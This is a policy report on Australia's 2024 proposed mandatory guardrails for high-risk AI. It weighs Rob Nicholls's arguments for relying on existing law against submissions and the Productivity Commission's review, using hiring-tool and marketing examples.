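# Rob Nicholls on Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI

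## What the government proposed in September 2024

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten binding duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) in settings where it could do serious harm. They included testing a system before release, keeping records and making sure a person can step in when the system goes wrong. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, published them in a consultation document (the proposals paper) alongside a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which businesses could follow immediately. The government has since dropped the binding guardrails.

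Rob Nicholls, who assessed the proposals and has continued to write about how Australia should regulate technology, works on competition law and digital regulation. He joined the University of New South Wales (UNSW) business school in September 2015, according to his ANZSOG directory entry, *Rob Nicholls*. In July 2024 the Association for Data-Driven Marketing and Advertising (ADMA) appointed him manager of regulatory and policy, as Shapiro (2024) reported in *ADMA appoints Dr. Rob Nicholls as manager, regulatory and policy*. By April 2025 he was a senior research associate at the University of Sydney. *Dr. Rob Nicholls* (Law Society of NSW, 2025) also lists an engineering degree, a period at Australia's competition regulator and twelve years at the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

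### From discussion paper to proposals paper

Husic dated the government's work from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At the launch of the proposals, recorded in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, he said the government had decided about six months later to consult. It issued a discussion paper in 2023, and most respondents said voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough where the risks were high. In January 2024 the government accepted this view in its interim response. The government also promised to leave low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather, largely alone.

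A temporary AI Expert Group then advised on binding rules. Its members included Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). Bill Simpson-Young, the chief executive of Gradient Institute, was also a member. The institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024) describes its part.

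In its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued that existing law has gaps. Australian businesses that use AI must already comply with privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and other laws. But many of those laws cover the business that uses a model and not the company that built it, and they tend to apply after the harm has happened. The department wanted duties that applied earlier, just as medicines law already requires evidence of safety before a product goes on sale. It left open whether to put these duties into existing laws, a framework law or a standalone AI Act.

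Husic released both documents on 5 September and announced in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024) that the public had four weeks, until 4 October, to respond. In Scimex's collection of expert reactions, *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*, Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, objected that such a short window favoured well-funded technology companies over civil society. The University of Sydney told the department that it had lacked time before the deadline to consult its Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander staff leaders on a question about harms to First Nations people.

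### High-risk because of its use

An AI system could fall under the guardrails because of how people use it or because it runs on a general-purpose model. Organisations would assess the use themselves, taking six principles into account. Five each cover a kind of harm, and the sixth covers how severe and widespread the harm would be.

A tool that ranks job applicants is a good test of the principles. Husic gave hiring as his simple example of high-risk AI, and the department also classed an automated CV scanner as high-risk if it determines a person's suitability for a job. The department cited access to work and discrimination as its reasons. The principles apply to such a tool as follows.

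- (a) *Human rights.* Federal human rights law in Australia deals largely with discrimination by age, disability, race or sex. A model that learns from past hiring can repeat past bias on any of these grounds; Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that favoured men. The principle exempts impacts that have a justification, but an employer would struggle to find one for a ranking that marks women down.
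- (b) *Physical or mental health and safety.* The link here is weak. Rejection may distress an applicant, but the tool does not control anything that could injure one.
- (c) *Legal or similarly significant effects.* Missing out on a job seldom changes a person's legal rights. The department nevertheless counted online recruitment without human intervention among the "similarly significant" effects. A tool that rejects people automatically therefore fits this principle better than one that sorts a pile which a recruiter then reads in full.
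- (d) *Harm to groups.* If the tool consistently ranks First Nations applicants or women lower, the harm goes beyond the individuals who lost a job and reaches the group.
- (e) *Harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.* Much depends on scale. One small firm's tool can do little to society at large, whereas a product that screens applicants for hundreds of employers could shut the same people out of work everywhere.
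- (f) *Severity and extent.* The organisation would weigh the number of applicants, who they are, what they stand to lose, how likely the harm is and how well its precautions work. For a tool that turns people away unseen, the answer points to high risk. The department's contrasting example was software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records.

The CV scanner is a fairly easy case, but the principles give less help with borderline ones. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, complained in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) that nobody could tell whether a system had to meet one principle, several or all of them. The department had written only that organisations should consider the principles "as a whole". It could have said that one kind of harm is enough if it is serious,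 as its own example suggests. The CV scanner poses a serious risk of discrimination but hardly affects health or safety, so it would not count as high-risk if a system had to meet every principle.

The AIIA feared that reading because principles (a) and (e) are broad enough to cover low-risk uses. It wanted a much higher threshold, a clear and imminent threat of harm, with the emphasis on principle (b). The hiring tool would probably fail that test if it were applied strictly, although the AIIA also accepted that a short list of high-risk uses could cover clear risks to human rights.

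The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, an institutional submission from its Office of General Counsel, made a more practical complaint about principle (f). The university found the other five principles sound but could not see how an organisation would know when it had crossed the threshold in (f). It asked for ways to rate harm, such as whether it could be reversed, and for likelihood to count as well as severity. It also asked whether an organisation should assess the risk before or after taking precautions. The department's commentary on the principle partly addresses these points because it mentions both likelihood and the effectiveness of precautions. The principle itself mentions neither, so a business reading only the text of a future law would have had to guess how to treat them.

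A list of high-risk uses would give more certainty than principles. The European Union has one in its AI Act, Canada had one in a draft law, and both included recruitment. The department leaned towards principles because a list can cover harmless uses in a risky field, but it asked respondents which they preferred. The University of Sydney chose principles, arguing that a list would soon go out of date. The AIIA wanted principles and a short, regularly reviewed list.

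### General-purpose AI

The department proposed to treat all general-purpose AI models as high-risk, whatever use their owners intended, and to apply the guardrails to them. It defined such a model as one that can serve many different purposes, either as it stands or after adaptation. This includes the large language models behind ChatGPT and similar products.

The reason was that the six principles only work when somebody can foresee how a system will be used. A company that builds a CV scanner knows that employers will scan CVs with it, but a company that builds a general-purpose model cannot list everything that its customers, or their customers, will do with it. The department thought that by the time a particular harm became apparent, it might be too late to prevent it. It also argued that because most highly capable models come from overseas, rules that match those of other countries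 would cost companies less. This second argument only partly supports the proposal. Canada's draft law did cover all general-purpose models, but the European Union set minimum requirements for all of them and kept its heavier duties for those that pose a "systemic risk".

The government had not fully settled the question. Elsewhere in the proposals paper, the department limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models. It also asked whether the guardrails should cover all general-purpose models or only those above a threshold, based for example on computing power or a scientific panel's judgement. Husic told reporters only that generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, was "more likely to be high risk".

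The main objection to the definition was that it treated every general-purpose model as high-risk and so would catch harmless uses. The University of Sydney gave the example of its own chatbot, which answers questions about university policies and procedures. The university said the chatbot could be high-risk if released to students without further work, but saw no such danger in giving it to a few policy staff who know its limits and use it to save time. The model is the same in both cases, so the risk must come from the setting. The AIIA's examples were customer-service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications. Both submissions warned that the rule would hold back innovation.

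These examples are convincing, but they concern finished systems, and the department was worried about the underlying models. A university knows who uses its chatbot, but the model's developer does not. Placing duties on the developer could meet the department's concern without classifying every chatbot as high-risk. The University of Sydney asked whether the government meant the models or the finished systems. The distinction is hard to maintain, however, because Australian organisations often modify foreign models, and the department's draft definition of a developer included anyone who "adapts" a model. A university that adapted a model might therefore have taken on a developer's duties.

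Noetel, by contrast, wanted heavier duties on general-purpose systems that might pose systemic risks. In his comments for Scimex, he said these duties should fall on frontier AI companies, because Australian businesses have little practical control over a model they cannot inspect. A two-level approach like Europe's would have addressed his concern and much of the universities' and industry's complaint. The department had left this option open by asking whether general-purpose models should face only some of the guardrails, or different ones.

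### The ten guardrails

The department divided the duties between developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. In the hiring example, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. An organisation that builds its own tool would be both. The department generally wanted each duty to fall on whoever has the information and power to deal with the risk.

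Three guardrails deal with the quality and safety of the system. Guardrail 2, on risk management, would require the developer to identify risks and plan how to reduce them, and the deployer to follow the instructions, manage the risks of its own use and watch for new ones. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to consider every foreseeable use. Guardrail 3 would require the developer to check the quality of its data, record where the data came from and store it securely, and the deployer to do the same for any data it adds. Guardrail 4 would require the developer to test the model before release and keep refining the system afterwards, and the deployer to monitor it in operation. The company behind a hiring tool would presumably have to compare the tool's accuracy for different groups of applicants, as the department expected for facial recognition. Developers of general-purpose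 models would also have to deliberately probe them for dangerous capabilities.

The AIIA objected to guardrail 3's requirement to disclose the sources of training data. It argued that disclosure would give away trade secrets and tell a deployer little, because a model can be trained on good data and still do badly at a particular job. It preferred tests of the model's output. Such tests would reveal a biased ranking more directly than a description of the data, but they would not show whether the developer had obtained the data lawfully, which guardrail 3 also covers.

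The next three guardrails protect people affected by AI. Guardrail 5 requires human oversight. The developer must build the system so that a person can understand it and intervene, and the deployer must train the overseers. The department accepted that a person cannot always be involved in real time, and that involvement may even make a system less reliable. In such cases, someone must be able to review and reverse the result. Guardrail 6 requires the deployer to tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are interacting with AI. The deployer must also make its best efforts to label AI-generated content, using tools that the developer builds in where technically feasible. Guardrail 7 applies only to the deployer, which must provide a process for complaints and challenges. A rejected job applicant would depend on all three to learn that software had ranked the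 applicants, contest the result, and reach a person at the employer who could change it.

The remaining four guardrails would make it possible to hold organisations to account. Guardrail 1 would require developers and deployers to publish who is responsible for what and how they intend to comply. Under guardrail 8, developers would have to tell deployers what the system can and cannot do, and deployers would have to report incidents back to developers. Guardrail 9 would require both to keep records and give them to the authorities on request. Developers' records would cover design, data and testing, and deployers' records would cover use. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose the training to the government.

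Guardrail 10 calls for a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the other guardrails. The developer is responsible for the assessment before deployment, and the deployer may need a new one if it retrains or significantly changes the system. The department had not decided whether the assessor could be the developer itself, a third party or a government body. The AIIA opposed compulsory outside audits because AI auditors had no agreed professional standards. That was a fair description of the market in 2024, but self-assessment by developers gives the public weaker assurance, which would then depend more on the records kept under guardrail 9.

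Husic would not say whether breaches would lead to fines, leaving enforcement to the consultation. Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thought the proposed duties were so high-level that they would encourage a culture of compliance without improving practice, as quoted in Cosmos' *Government’s new “AI guardrails” draw mixed response from experts*. Tapani Rinta-Kahila of the University of Queensland was more hopeful. He pointed to Robodebt, the Australian government's automated debt-recovery scheme, whose victims had no proper process for challenging its results. Guardrail 7 specifically addresses that failure, so Cohney's criticism is harder to sustain there than for a duty such as publishing an accountability process.

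### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

The voluntary standard, since replaced, also had ten guardrails, and the first nine closely match the proposed mandatory ones. For the tenth, the proposals paper requires a conformity assessment, while the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) asks organisations to engage with the people their systems affect and to evaluate their needs, "with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness". An employer following the standard would thus talk to applicants and staff about its hiring tool but would not have to certify it. The department expected the standard's advice on records, transparency and testing to prepare businesses for certification later. The mandatory scheme also included consultation with affected people, but the department treated it as part of risk management rather than as a separate guardrail.

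The mandatory guardrails would bind developers and deployers of high-risk AI, while the standard was for all Australian organisations, whatever the level of risk, although Husic's media release presented it as guidance for businesses "where their use is high risk". The standard's first version covered both developers and deployers but concentrated on deployers, because they make up most of the businesses that use AI in Australia and had told the department that they most needed help. The next version was to add more technical guidance for developers. In the meantime the department advised deployers on procurement, so that an employer buying a hiring tool could write the guardrails into its contract with the supplier.

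Husic saw the standard as a way for companies to start before there was any law. At the press conference he cited a survey, the Responsible AI Index, in which about 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI but less than a third followed best practice.

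## The three regulatory options and Nicholls's assessment of them

### Nicholls's view in 2023

Eleven months before the proposals paper came out, Nicholls (2023) argued in *Regulating the New* that new technology rarely needs new law. He was giving the Charles Todd Oration, an annual lecture named after the official who completed the telegraph line from Adelaide to Darwin in 1872. He began with three cases in which Australian governments had responded to a communications problem through public ownership. South Australia built the telegraph line. In the 1920s the Commonwealth took just over half of the company that held the country's radio patents. Much later, the government built a national broadband network after a lightly regulated market failed in fixed-line telecommunications. Nicholls did not think ownership was still an option, because a government can only nationalise what is inside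 its borders.

His alternative was to start with existing laws. He used MySpace as an example of how a regulator who writes new rules early may define the problem wrongly. In 2007 the social network was signing up 320,000 users a day, and a regulator could reasonably have concluded that it was becoming a monopoly and needed special rules, but Facebook overtook it the next year.

Nicholls also thought that "the absence of regulatory tools is incredibly rare", and gave generative AI as an example. OpenAI, Google and Meta each publish a model card, a document that describes a model's training data, test results, limitations and biases. Publishing the card is conduct in trade or commerce, may count as a representation about the product, and shapes what customers can reasonably expect. Australian consumer law covers all three, so a regulator could act on a misleading card without an AI statute.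 He was comfortable with disclaimers warning that a chatbot may make things up, because he saw no point in regulating what cannot be changed. He thought AI-generated images used for bullying needed an immediate response, but agreed with the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, that the problem was more their publication on social media than their creation.

The model-card argument works for a customer who relied on a false statement, but much less well for someone rejected by a hiring tool, who bought nothing and has probably never seen the card. A developer could also reduce its legal exposure by publishing a vaguer card. And existing powers do little if nobody uses them. Nicholls himself noted that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, had not used its revised powers over misuse of market power against the largest technology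 companies.

Nicholls expected direct regulation for new technology. He wanted it to be systematic and based on outcomes, so that the law sets a measurable result and the business works out how to achieve it. He also wanted consumers to help design the rules, as they do in the energy sector. He criticized co-regulation, in which an industry writes its own code and a regulator can impose binding rules if the code fails. In his experience this often meant self-regulation, and businesses resisted when the regulator tried to enforce anything. He was not arguing for light regulation, and admitted that he had warned of "stifling innovation" on behalf of clients. He said a regulator often cannot tell whether a company that uses the phrase is bluffing or about to leave the market. He also thought governments should promise businesses predictability rather than certainty, which no regulator could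 deliver.

The 2024 guardrails only partly fit this. They leave businesses considerable freedom over method, but most prescribe a process, such as managing risks or keeping records, and few set a result that a regulator could measure.

### Three ways to make the guardrails binding

The department intended to clarify existing laws whichever option the government chose. The options themselves concerned the new duties in the guardrails, so none of them matches Nicholls's position in 2023, which was to apply existing law before adding to it. The domain-specific option comes closest, but it too would have required new legal duties.

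Under the domain-specific option, each government agency would review its own laws and add any missing guardrails. Existing regulators would enforce the amended laws. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources compared this to the approach of Rishi Sunak's government in Britain, which had proposed five principles for regulators to apply in their own fields. Businesses already know the existing laws, a company in a single sector would face little duplication, and the government could learn from experience.

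The department's list of drawbacks was longer. Agencies might define AI differently, and some regulators might delay the work because they had other priorities or lacked money or technical skill. Regulators would have only the powers existing law gives them, so they could require checks before release only in fields such as medicines, where the law already allows it. Companies working across several sectors would face several sets of rules. The department thought this option would probably take longer than a single economy-wide reform and might still need parts of the other two. Britain's experience gave some support to that view. By February 2024 the Sunak government was considering binding requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, and in July its successor announced plans to legislate.

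The framework option would put the definition of high-risk AI and the guardrails into one new law. A guardrail would bind a business only once another law referred to it, and that other law's regulator would then enforce it using existing penalties. The department's precedent was the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which sets out standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers for use under other Acts. The department expected agencies to adopt the guardrails unless they had compelling reasons not to.

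This option would give businesses one set of definitions, which matters most to companies with general-purpose models because they may answer to several regulators at once. The department listed closing the gaps between existing laws among the benefits, but said among the limitations that gaps would remain. The second statement is more convincing, because a law that works only through other laws cannot reach a company that none of them covers. That company would often be a developer. The option would also take time, since several agencies would have to agree to change their laws at about the same time.

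The whole-of-economy option was an Australian AI Act whose guardrails would bind developers and deployers directly. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Regulating AI* describes it as creating a new AI regulator, although the department also allowed for giving an existing regulator wider powers. The Act would set minimum requirements across the economy, but a sector's own law would take precedence where it already met or exceeded them, much as Canada's draft AI law excluded medical devices.

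Of the three options, only this one would make both definitions and enforcement consistent. It would also extend duties to developers without relying on older laws, and a single regulator could build expertise and share it. The department's concerns were duplicated obligations, difficult coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to find or set up the right regulator. It thought good drafting could deal with the first two. That seems optimistic, because the exemptions would depend on agencies agreeing who covers what, and the department had listed the need for such agreement as a drawback of the framework option.

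### The hiring tool under each option

The department did not say who would regulate an employer's applicant-ranking tool under each option. The table applies its descriptions of the options to such a tool, using the federal laws most likely to matter.

| Option | Law that would bind the employer | Who would enforce it | Position of the software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | Discrimination, workplace and privacy Acts, each with its own version of the guardrails | Australian Human Rights Commission, Fair Work Ombudsman and Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, each under its own Act | Bound only where one of these Acts already covers it |
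| Framework | The same Acts, amended to refer to one set of guardrails | The same three bodies, with their existing powers and penalties | Largely the same, though with common definitions |
| Whole-of-economy | The AI Act, alongside the existing Acts | An AI regulator for the guardrails, and the three existing bodies for their own Acts | Bound directly by the AI Act |

The choice of option would affect testing most. An employer that buys a ranking tool can watch its results, but only the software company can examine the model before it goes on sale. Discrimination law deals mainly with complaints from people who believe they have already been treated unfairly. Rejected applicants could use it under any of the options if they knew software had ranked them and had some evidence of bias. An AI Act could require the software company to test for that bias before selling the tool.

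The drawback is that the employer would have to deal with an extra regulator. It might have to show the AI regulator its records and then answer to another body for a discrimination complaint about the same ranking. The department's rule of precedence would not help much, because it applies only where existing law already provides the same protection, and discrimination law does not generally require anyone to test software before using it.

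### Nicholls on enforcement in September 2024

Twelve days after Husic released the proposals, Nicholls published an article on the government's record in regulating social media. The article and the oration show how he was thinking about regulation around the time of the consultation. Neither discusses the proposals paper or gives his view of its definition of high-risk AI, its three options or the voluntary standard, so this report infers how his arguments apply to the guardrails.

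In *How well is the Australian government regulating social media?*, Nicholls (2024) compared Meta, the owner of Facebook, with X, formerly Twitter. Meta resisted rules on age verification but usually responded to takedown notices, partly because it had a team in Australia to deal with them. X had little presence there and did not respond in the same way. Nicholls wrote that Brazil had shut X down mainly because the company had no lawyer in the country whom the authorities could serve with notices. He wrote that "regulatory enforcement requires someone to be regulated", and that without a business to regulate it is hard even to tell whether a rule works.

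This matters for the guardrails because most highly capable models come from overseas. An AI Act's main advantage is that it would cover developers, but a legal duty on a foreign developer is hard to enforce if the developer has no staff or assets in Australia, and none of the ten guardrails would require it to have any. The other two options would avoid this difficulty only by placing most of the burden on Australian deployers, who are easy to find but cannot inspect the model. All three options therefore seem to need some way of making foreign developers answerable in Australia, so Nicholls's point does not favour any one of them. He returned to this problem in 2025 and 2026, when he proposed licensing.

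A local office would not solve the problem either. Meta had one but still told Parliament that it might block news in Australia, as it had in Canada, if the government forced it to negotiate payments with publishers. Nicholls concluded that good regulation depends on businesses at least tolerating it. A developer that disliked the guardrails could similarly withhold a model from Australian customers, although it would lose their business.

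In the article, Nicholls also discussed coordination between the four regulators that share responsibility for digital platforms: the ACCC, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner and the eSafety Commissioner. They meet as the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), which he called "important, but unfunded". He saw the forum as the basis for a stronger joint response to social media that could track money as well as content. All four had reason to be concerned about scam cryptocurrency advertisements, for example. He argued that proper funding would make coordination much easier and that a coherent approach from the four was the most likely way to improve matters.

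The department had said that the domain-specific option would need strong coordination from government. A funded DP-REG could supply some of that coordination, but not enough for the hiring tool, because only one of the three existing bodies in the table, the information commissioner, belongs to the forum. The government would also have to bring in the regulators responsible for discrimination and workplace law. Tony Carden of the University of the Sunshine Coast instead favoured a national agency. In comments for Scimex, he said Australia would need one to coordinate AI regulation and fit it together with existing law.

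Nicholls's criticisms of voluntary rules were aimed at businesses that regulate themselves. In the oration he compared self-regulation to the rules of a club, which a regulator can safely ignore as long as they do not harm consumers or keep competitors out. In the 2024 article he objected that Meta had designed its own age limits and then expected parents to enforce them. The government wrote the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, but businesses could still ignore it without penalty. Alex Jenkins of Curtin University, also writing for Scimex, made this objection to the standard directly and named CV filtering as one area where it left people exposed. Jenkins added that start-ups would benefit from more freedom to experiment.

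### The division among submissions

The department received 300 submissions. Swan (2024), in *Time-Consuming and Costly*, reported overwhelming support for regulating high-risk AI but sharp disagreement over how to do it. Human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted a standalone Act. The four largest banks and the Technology Council of Australia, whose members include Atlassian, Canva and Telstra, opposed one.

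Supporters of an Act wanted rules that were clear and enforceable everywhere. The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, the union for journalists and performers, complained that people were already using generative AI to steal its members' work, and thought only an economy-wide Act would deliver what the government had promised. The University of Sydney noticed that many businesses, including large ones, did not know what they were allowed to do with AI, and thought this confusion was holding back innovation. It asked for an independent specialist regulator to enforce the rules and give practical help. This was the university's position and not necessarily Nicholls's. The university acknowledged that its community held diverse views and encouraged members to make their own submissions.

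The Tech Council argued that a new regulator would take time and money and would draw attention away from improving digital regulation more generally. It also feared silos, meaning that knowledge of AI would collect in one agency when every regulator needed it. The department had used the same word against the domain-specific option, but it meant that each sector would develop its own rules. Both concerns are reasonable. Regulating a hiring tool requires an understanding of both discrimination law and how a model can learn bias, and neither a lone AI regulator nor an unassisted human rights commission is likely to have both.

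The banks may have opposed a new Act because it offered them more paperwork and little additional clarity. The department noted that financial companies already have many obligations that affect their use of AI. An employer in a lightly regulated industry would have fewer existing rules to rely on.

Some respondents preferred other approaches. Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, recommended the framework option for the near term, together with mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data, asked the government to set objectives for each sector before adopting any guardrails. Its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) also warned against rules that single out AI when other causes produce the same risks. The Center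 doubted that more regulation would raise public trust, which it said tends to grow as people gain experience with a technology. The point about trust is a fair challenge to one of the department's arguments, but preventing discrimination would be worth doing even if trust stayed the same.

The most direct contradiction of Nicholls's 2023 claim that regulators seldom lack tools came from another academic submission, in which Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that neither Australia's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of cases. Nicholls's examples were misleading statements and harmful images, which existing regulators can pursue once they appear. The department was more concerned with what developers do before release, where consumer law's control over false claims is no substitute for a duty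 to test. The disagreement about enforcement is smaller, because Nicholls had himself pointed to powers that the ACCC had not used and to an unfunded regulators' forum.

Nicholls's case for existing law is therefore strongest as advice on where to begin, since regulators could act on it without waiting for Parliament, which was a real advantage. The AIIA had urged the government, in a media release on the day of the launch, to put the guardrails in place before the next election. But Husic had still not chosen among the options in mid-October, when he was preparing to publish most of the submissions.

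## Nicholls's 2025 case for relying first on existing law

While the government was still considering the guardrails, Nicholls (2025), in *Why Aussie businesses don't need to wait for AI regulation*, told marketers that existing law gave them most of what they needed. He wrote the article, published on 17 February in the trade publication Mediaweek, as ADMA's manager of regulatory and advocacy. ADMA represents companies that use data to sell things, so its members would have borne some of the cost of new rules. That is a reason to look for evidence behind his claims about cost.

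### The argument

Nicholls started with the laws that already apply to AI. Consumer law prohibits misleading conduct whether a person or a machine is responsible for it. The Privacy Act covers how businesses collect, use and store data, and so affects how they train and use AI. The Australian Human Rights Commission expects AI to comply with anti-discrimination law. He also listed competition law but gave no example.

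He then argued that Australia's principles-based rules are not optional, because regulators can enforce them. He defined such rules as stating what a business must achieve, whether or not they also say how or mention a particular technology. The ban on misleading conduct fits this definition because it forbids misleading people and leaves a business to work out how to avoid it.

The definition is broad enough to include some of the guardrails. For example, a duty to provide meaningful human oversight states a result and leaves much of the method open. Principles also do not always keep a law simple. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, found in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) that the controls in the Privacy Act can turn consent and notification into box-ticking. It wanted to phase out the Act's thirteen privacy principles in favour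 of one duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably.

Nicholls argued that a rigid framework could burden local businesses because Australia has a small economy dominated by large companies. He also argued that excessive regulation could drive AI work offshore. He did not want Australia to copy other countries' laws. Critics had called the EU's AI Act too complex and rigid, and American policy was changing unpredictably. Britain was considering something between the two, and he thought Australia might do the same.

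Nicholls called new regulatory measures "almost certain". In the meantime, he advised businesses to assess risks, check for bias, control data quality and train the people who oversee important automated decisions. Much of this advice overlaps with the guardrails, so he differed with the department mainly over whether a new law should require these practices.

The article was friendlier to industry than his 2023 oration, in which he was wary of companies that complained of "stifling innovation". In 2025 he twice gave much the same warning about innovation himself. He also suggested that voluntary governance frameworks could give businesses clarity, although he still expected businesses to obey enforceable laws.

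### Two laws applied to marketing

Suppose a skincare company asks an AI tool for an advertisement, and the tool invents a customer, produces before-and-after photographs of her and claims that the cream removes wrinkles in a week. Australian consumer law prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that misleads people or is likely to. The ban applies even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone, so the company cannot excuse itself by blaming the software. The ACCC, a competitor or a customer could take it to court. Nicholls's argument works well in this case because the advertisement is unlawful without any AI statute.

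Consumer law does less before publication. The risk of a court case gives the company a good reason to check the claim, but the law has no general rule requiring the company to do so, or requiring the tool's developer to test how often the tool invents evidence. Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing the advertisement. Nicholls was writing about software that personalises marketing on a large scale, and a campaign might have thousands of versions that each reach only a few people, so the ACCC could easily miss the false ones. The guardrails would not necessarily have helped, because a skincare advertisement would probably not count as a high-risk use. They would more likely have applied to the general-purpose model behind the tool.

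Discrimination is harder to address under existing law. Nicholls asked what happens when an AI campaign unintentionally excludes a demographic group. For example, a landlord might advertise flats through a system designed to get the most enquiries for the money. If people over 60 seldom click, the system might gradually stop showing them the advertisement. Federal law prohibits age discrimination in housing, so an applicant whom the landlord rejected for being too old could complain to the Human Rights Commission. But someone who never saw the advertisement would first have to find out that it existed, then get the platform's data on who saw it and persuade a court that excluding them was unlawful discrimination.

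As with the hiring tool, the law generally requires no check in advance, and the flats may be gone by the time anyone complains. A check would reveal the exclusion, though it would not settle every case, because marketers routinely choose audiences and a retirement village has good reason to advertise to older people. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had found a related problem in content moderation, where software meant to block sexualised images had suppressed legitimate pictures of women's clothing. This can cut an online shop off from its customers without anyone deciding to do it.

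### Whether existing law is enough

In its proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already considered the case for relying on existing law and rejected it, writing that the current system was "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses". It was referring to systems that act without human involvement, affect many people quickly and produce results that even experts cannot always trace. Many laws assume that a human made the decision, so it is unclear whether the developer or the deployer is responsible. People may not know that AI has affected them or be able to prove it. Regulators often cannot see how a developer trained its model. The department also thought litigation was too slow and expensive a way to change an industry's practices.

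The older person in the housing example would face nearly all of these obstacles, but the skincare customer would face fewer, because the company responsible for the advertisement is easy to identify and the customer can read the false claim. Nicholls's general statement that existing law is a "solid foundation" is therefore much truer of consumer law than of discrimination law.

The department also gave an example that helps his case. A binding code under the Online Safety Act 2021, in effect since March 2024, requires search engines to take steps to keep AI features from returning child sexual abuse material, so an existing Act can impose duties before harm occurs. But the code came from co-regulation, which Nicholls had criticised in 2023. The eSafety Commissioner registered the industry's draft only after asking for changes to deal with generative AI, which suggests that co-regulation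 can work when the regulator is prepared to refuse a weak draft.

Later in 2025, the Productivity Commission took a position close to Nicholls's. In its August interim report, it urged the government to pause the mandatory guardrails, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). In *Regulating AI the right way* (2025), King and Abramson, the two commissioners responsible, denied that they wanted weaker protection. They proposed strengthening existing laws wherever AI exposed a gap and giving regulators the resources to enforce them.

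In its final report, the Productivity Commission proposed that each agency first look at how people use AI in its field, how much risk this adds and whether existing law covers that risk. If not, the government should improve enforcement or amend the law, preferably in terms that apply to any technology. The Commission would allow AI-specific rules, including the mandatory guardrails, only where these measures could not deal with the harm. The government had already turned to existing law in its National AI Plan when the report came out.

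The Commission had three objections to the guardrails. The government had designed them without first finding out what existing or technology-neutral law could do. They might treat every general-purpose model above an unspecified threshold as high-risk, including those behind common chatbots. And they regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, which do not directly prevent harm. The last objection is the weakest. Testing alone does not prevent discrimination, but a developer that never looks for bias is unlikely to remove it. The Commission acknowledged that Australia requires imported car models to meet design rules before anyone can drive them there, because technology-neutral rules would not make cars safe enough.

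Its best example of filling a gap was a 2024 amendment to the Criminal Code, which made it an offence to share sexual images of a person without consent, whether real or fake. The law deals with the harm and will still apply if the technology changes. It also shows the limits of the approach, because it punishes people who share the images but does not require developers to stop their models from making them.

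Critics worried more about delay. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) warned that people could suffer significant harm while safeguards were on hold. In its submission, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Law Council supported a review of the gaps, but according to the Productivity Commission, the Council had reservations about pausing the guardrails. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, suggested a quick review of priority laws while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission replied that the reviews had to come first, because otherwise nobody could say how the guardrails would fit with other laws.

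That is a good reason to finish the reviews before passing a law, but a poor reason to stop working on it, since the institute's plan would have let the reviews and the work on the law inform each other. The reviews were also uneven. The Commission knew of completed reviews by the health department, the medicines regulator and Treasury. Treasury found that consumer law might need a clearer definition of "manufacturer" to settle who in an AI supply chain owes existing duties. None of the three bodies is responsible for discrimination law, where the housing example suggests the gap is wider.

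### Would regulation drive AI work offshore?

Nicholls offered no evidence that it would. He cited no study and named no company that had left or threatened to. Evidence from outside his article better supports his claim that rules could burden local businesses. The Productivity Commission collected research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. One study found that venture investment in European technology fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States after the law took effect, and another found that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. Small firms bore a proportionally higher cost. The Commission cautioned that most of this evidence is short-term and that businesses may since have adapted.

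These studies cover one privacy law and measure lost investment and innovation rather than companies moving abroad. They also complicate Nicholls's point about Australia's concentrated economy. Large companies told the Commission that they already followed practices like the guardrails, so the burden would fall mainly on small companies. The department had asked how to reduce that burden and suggested simpler records for small businesses.

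Copyright is a closer case. Developers in Australia need permission to copy protected works for training, while some other countries allow exceptions. Several companies told the Productivity Commission that this made training elsewhere more attractive. But most training would probably happen overseas anyway. The United States has just under three-quarters of the world's computing power for AI, and all countries outside the US, China and the EU share less than 7 per cent.

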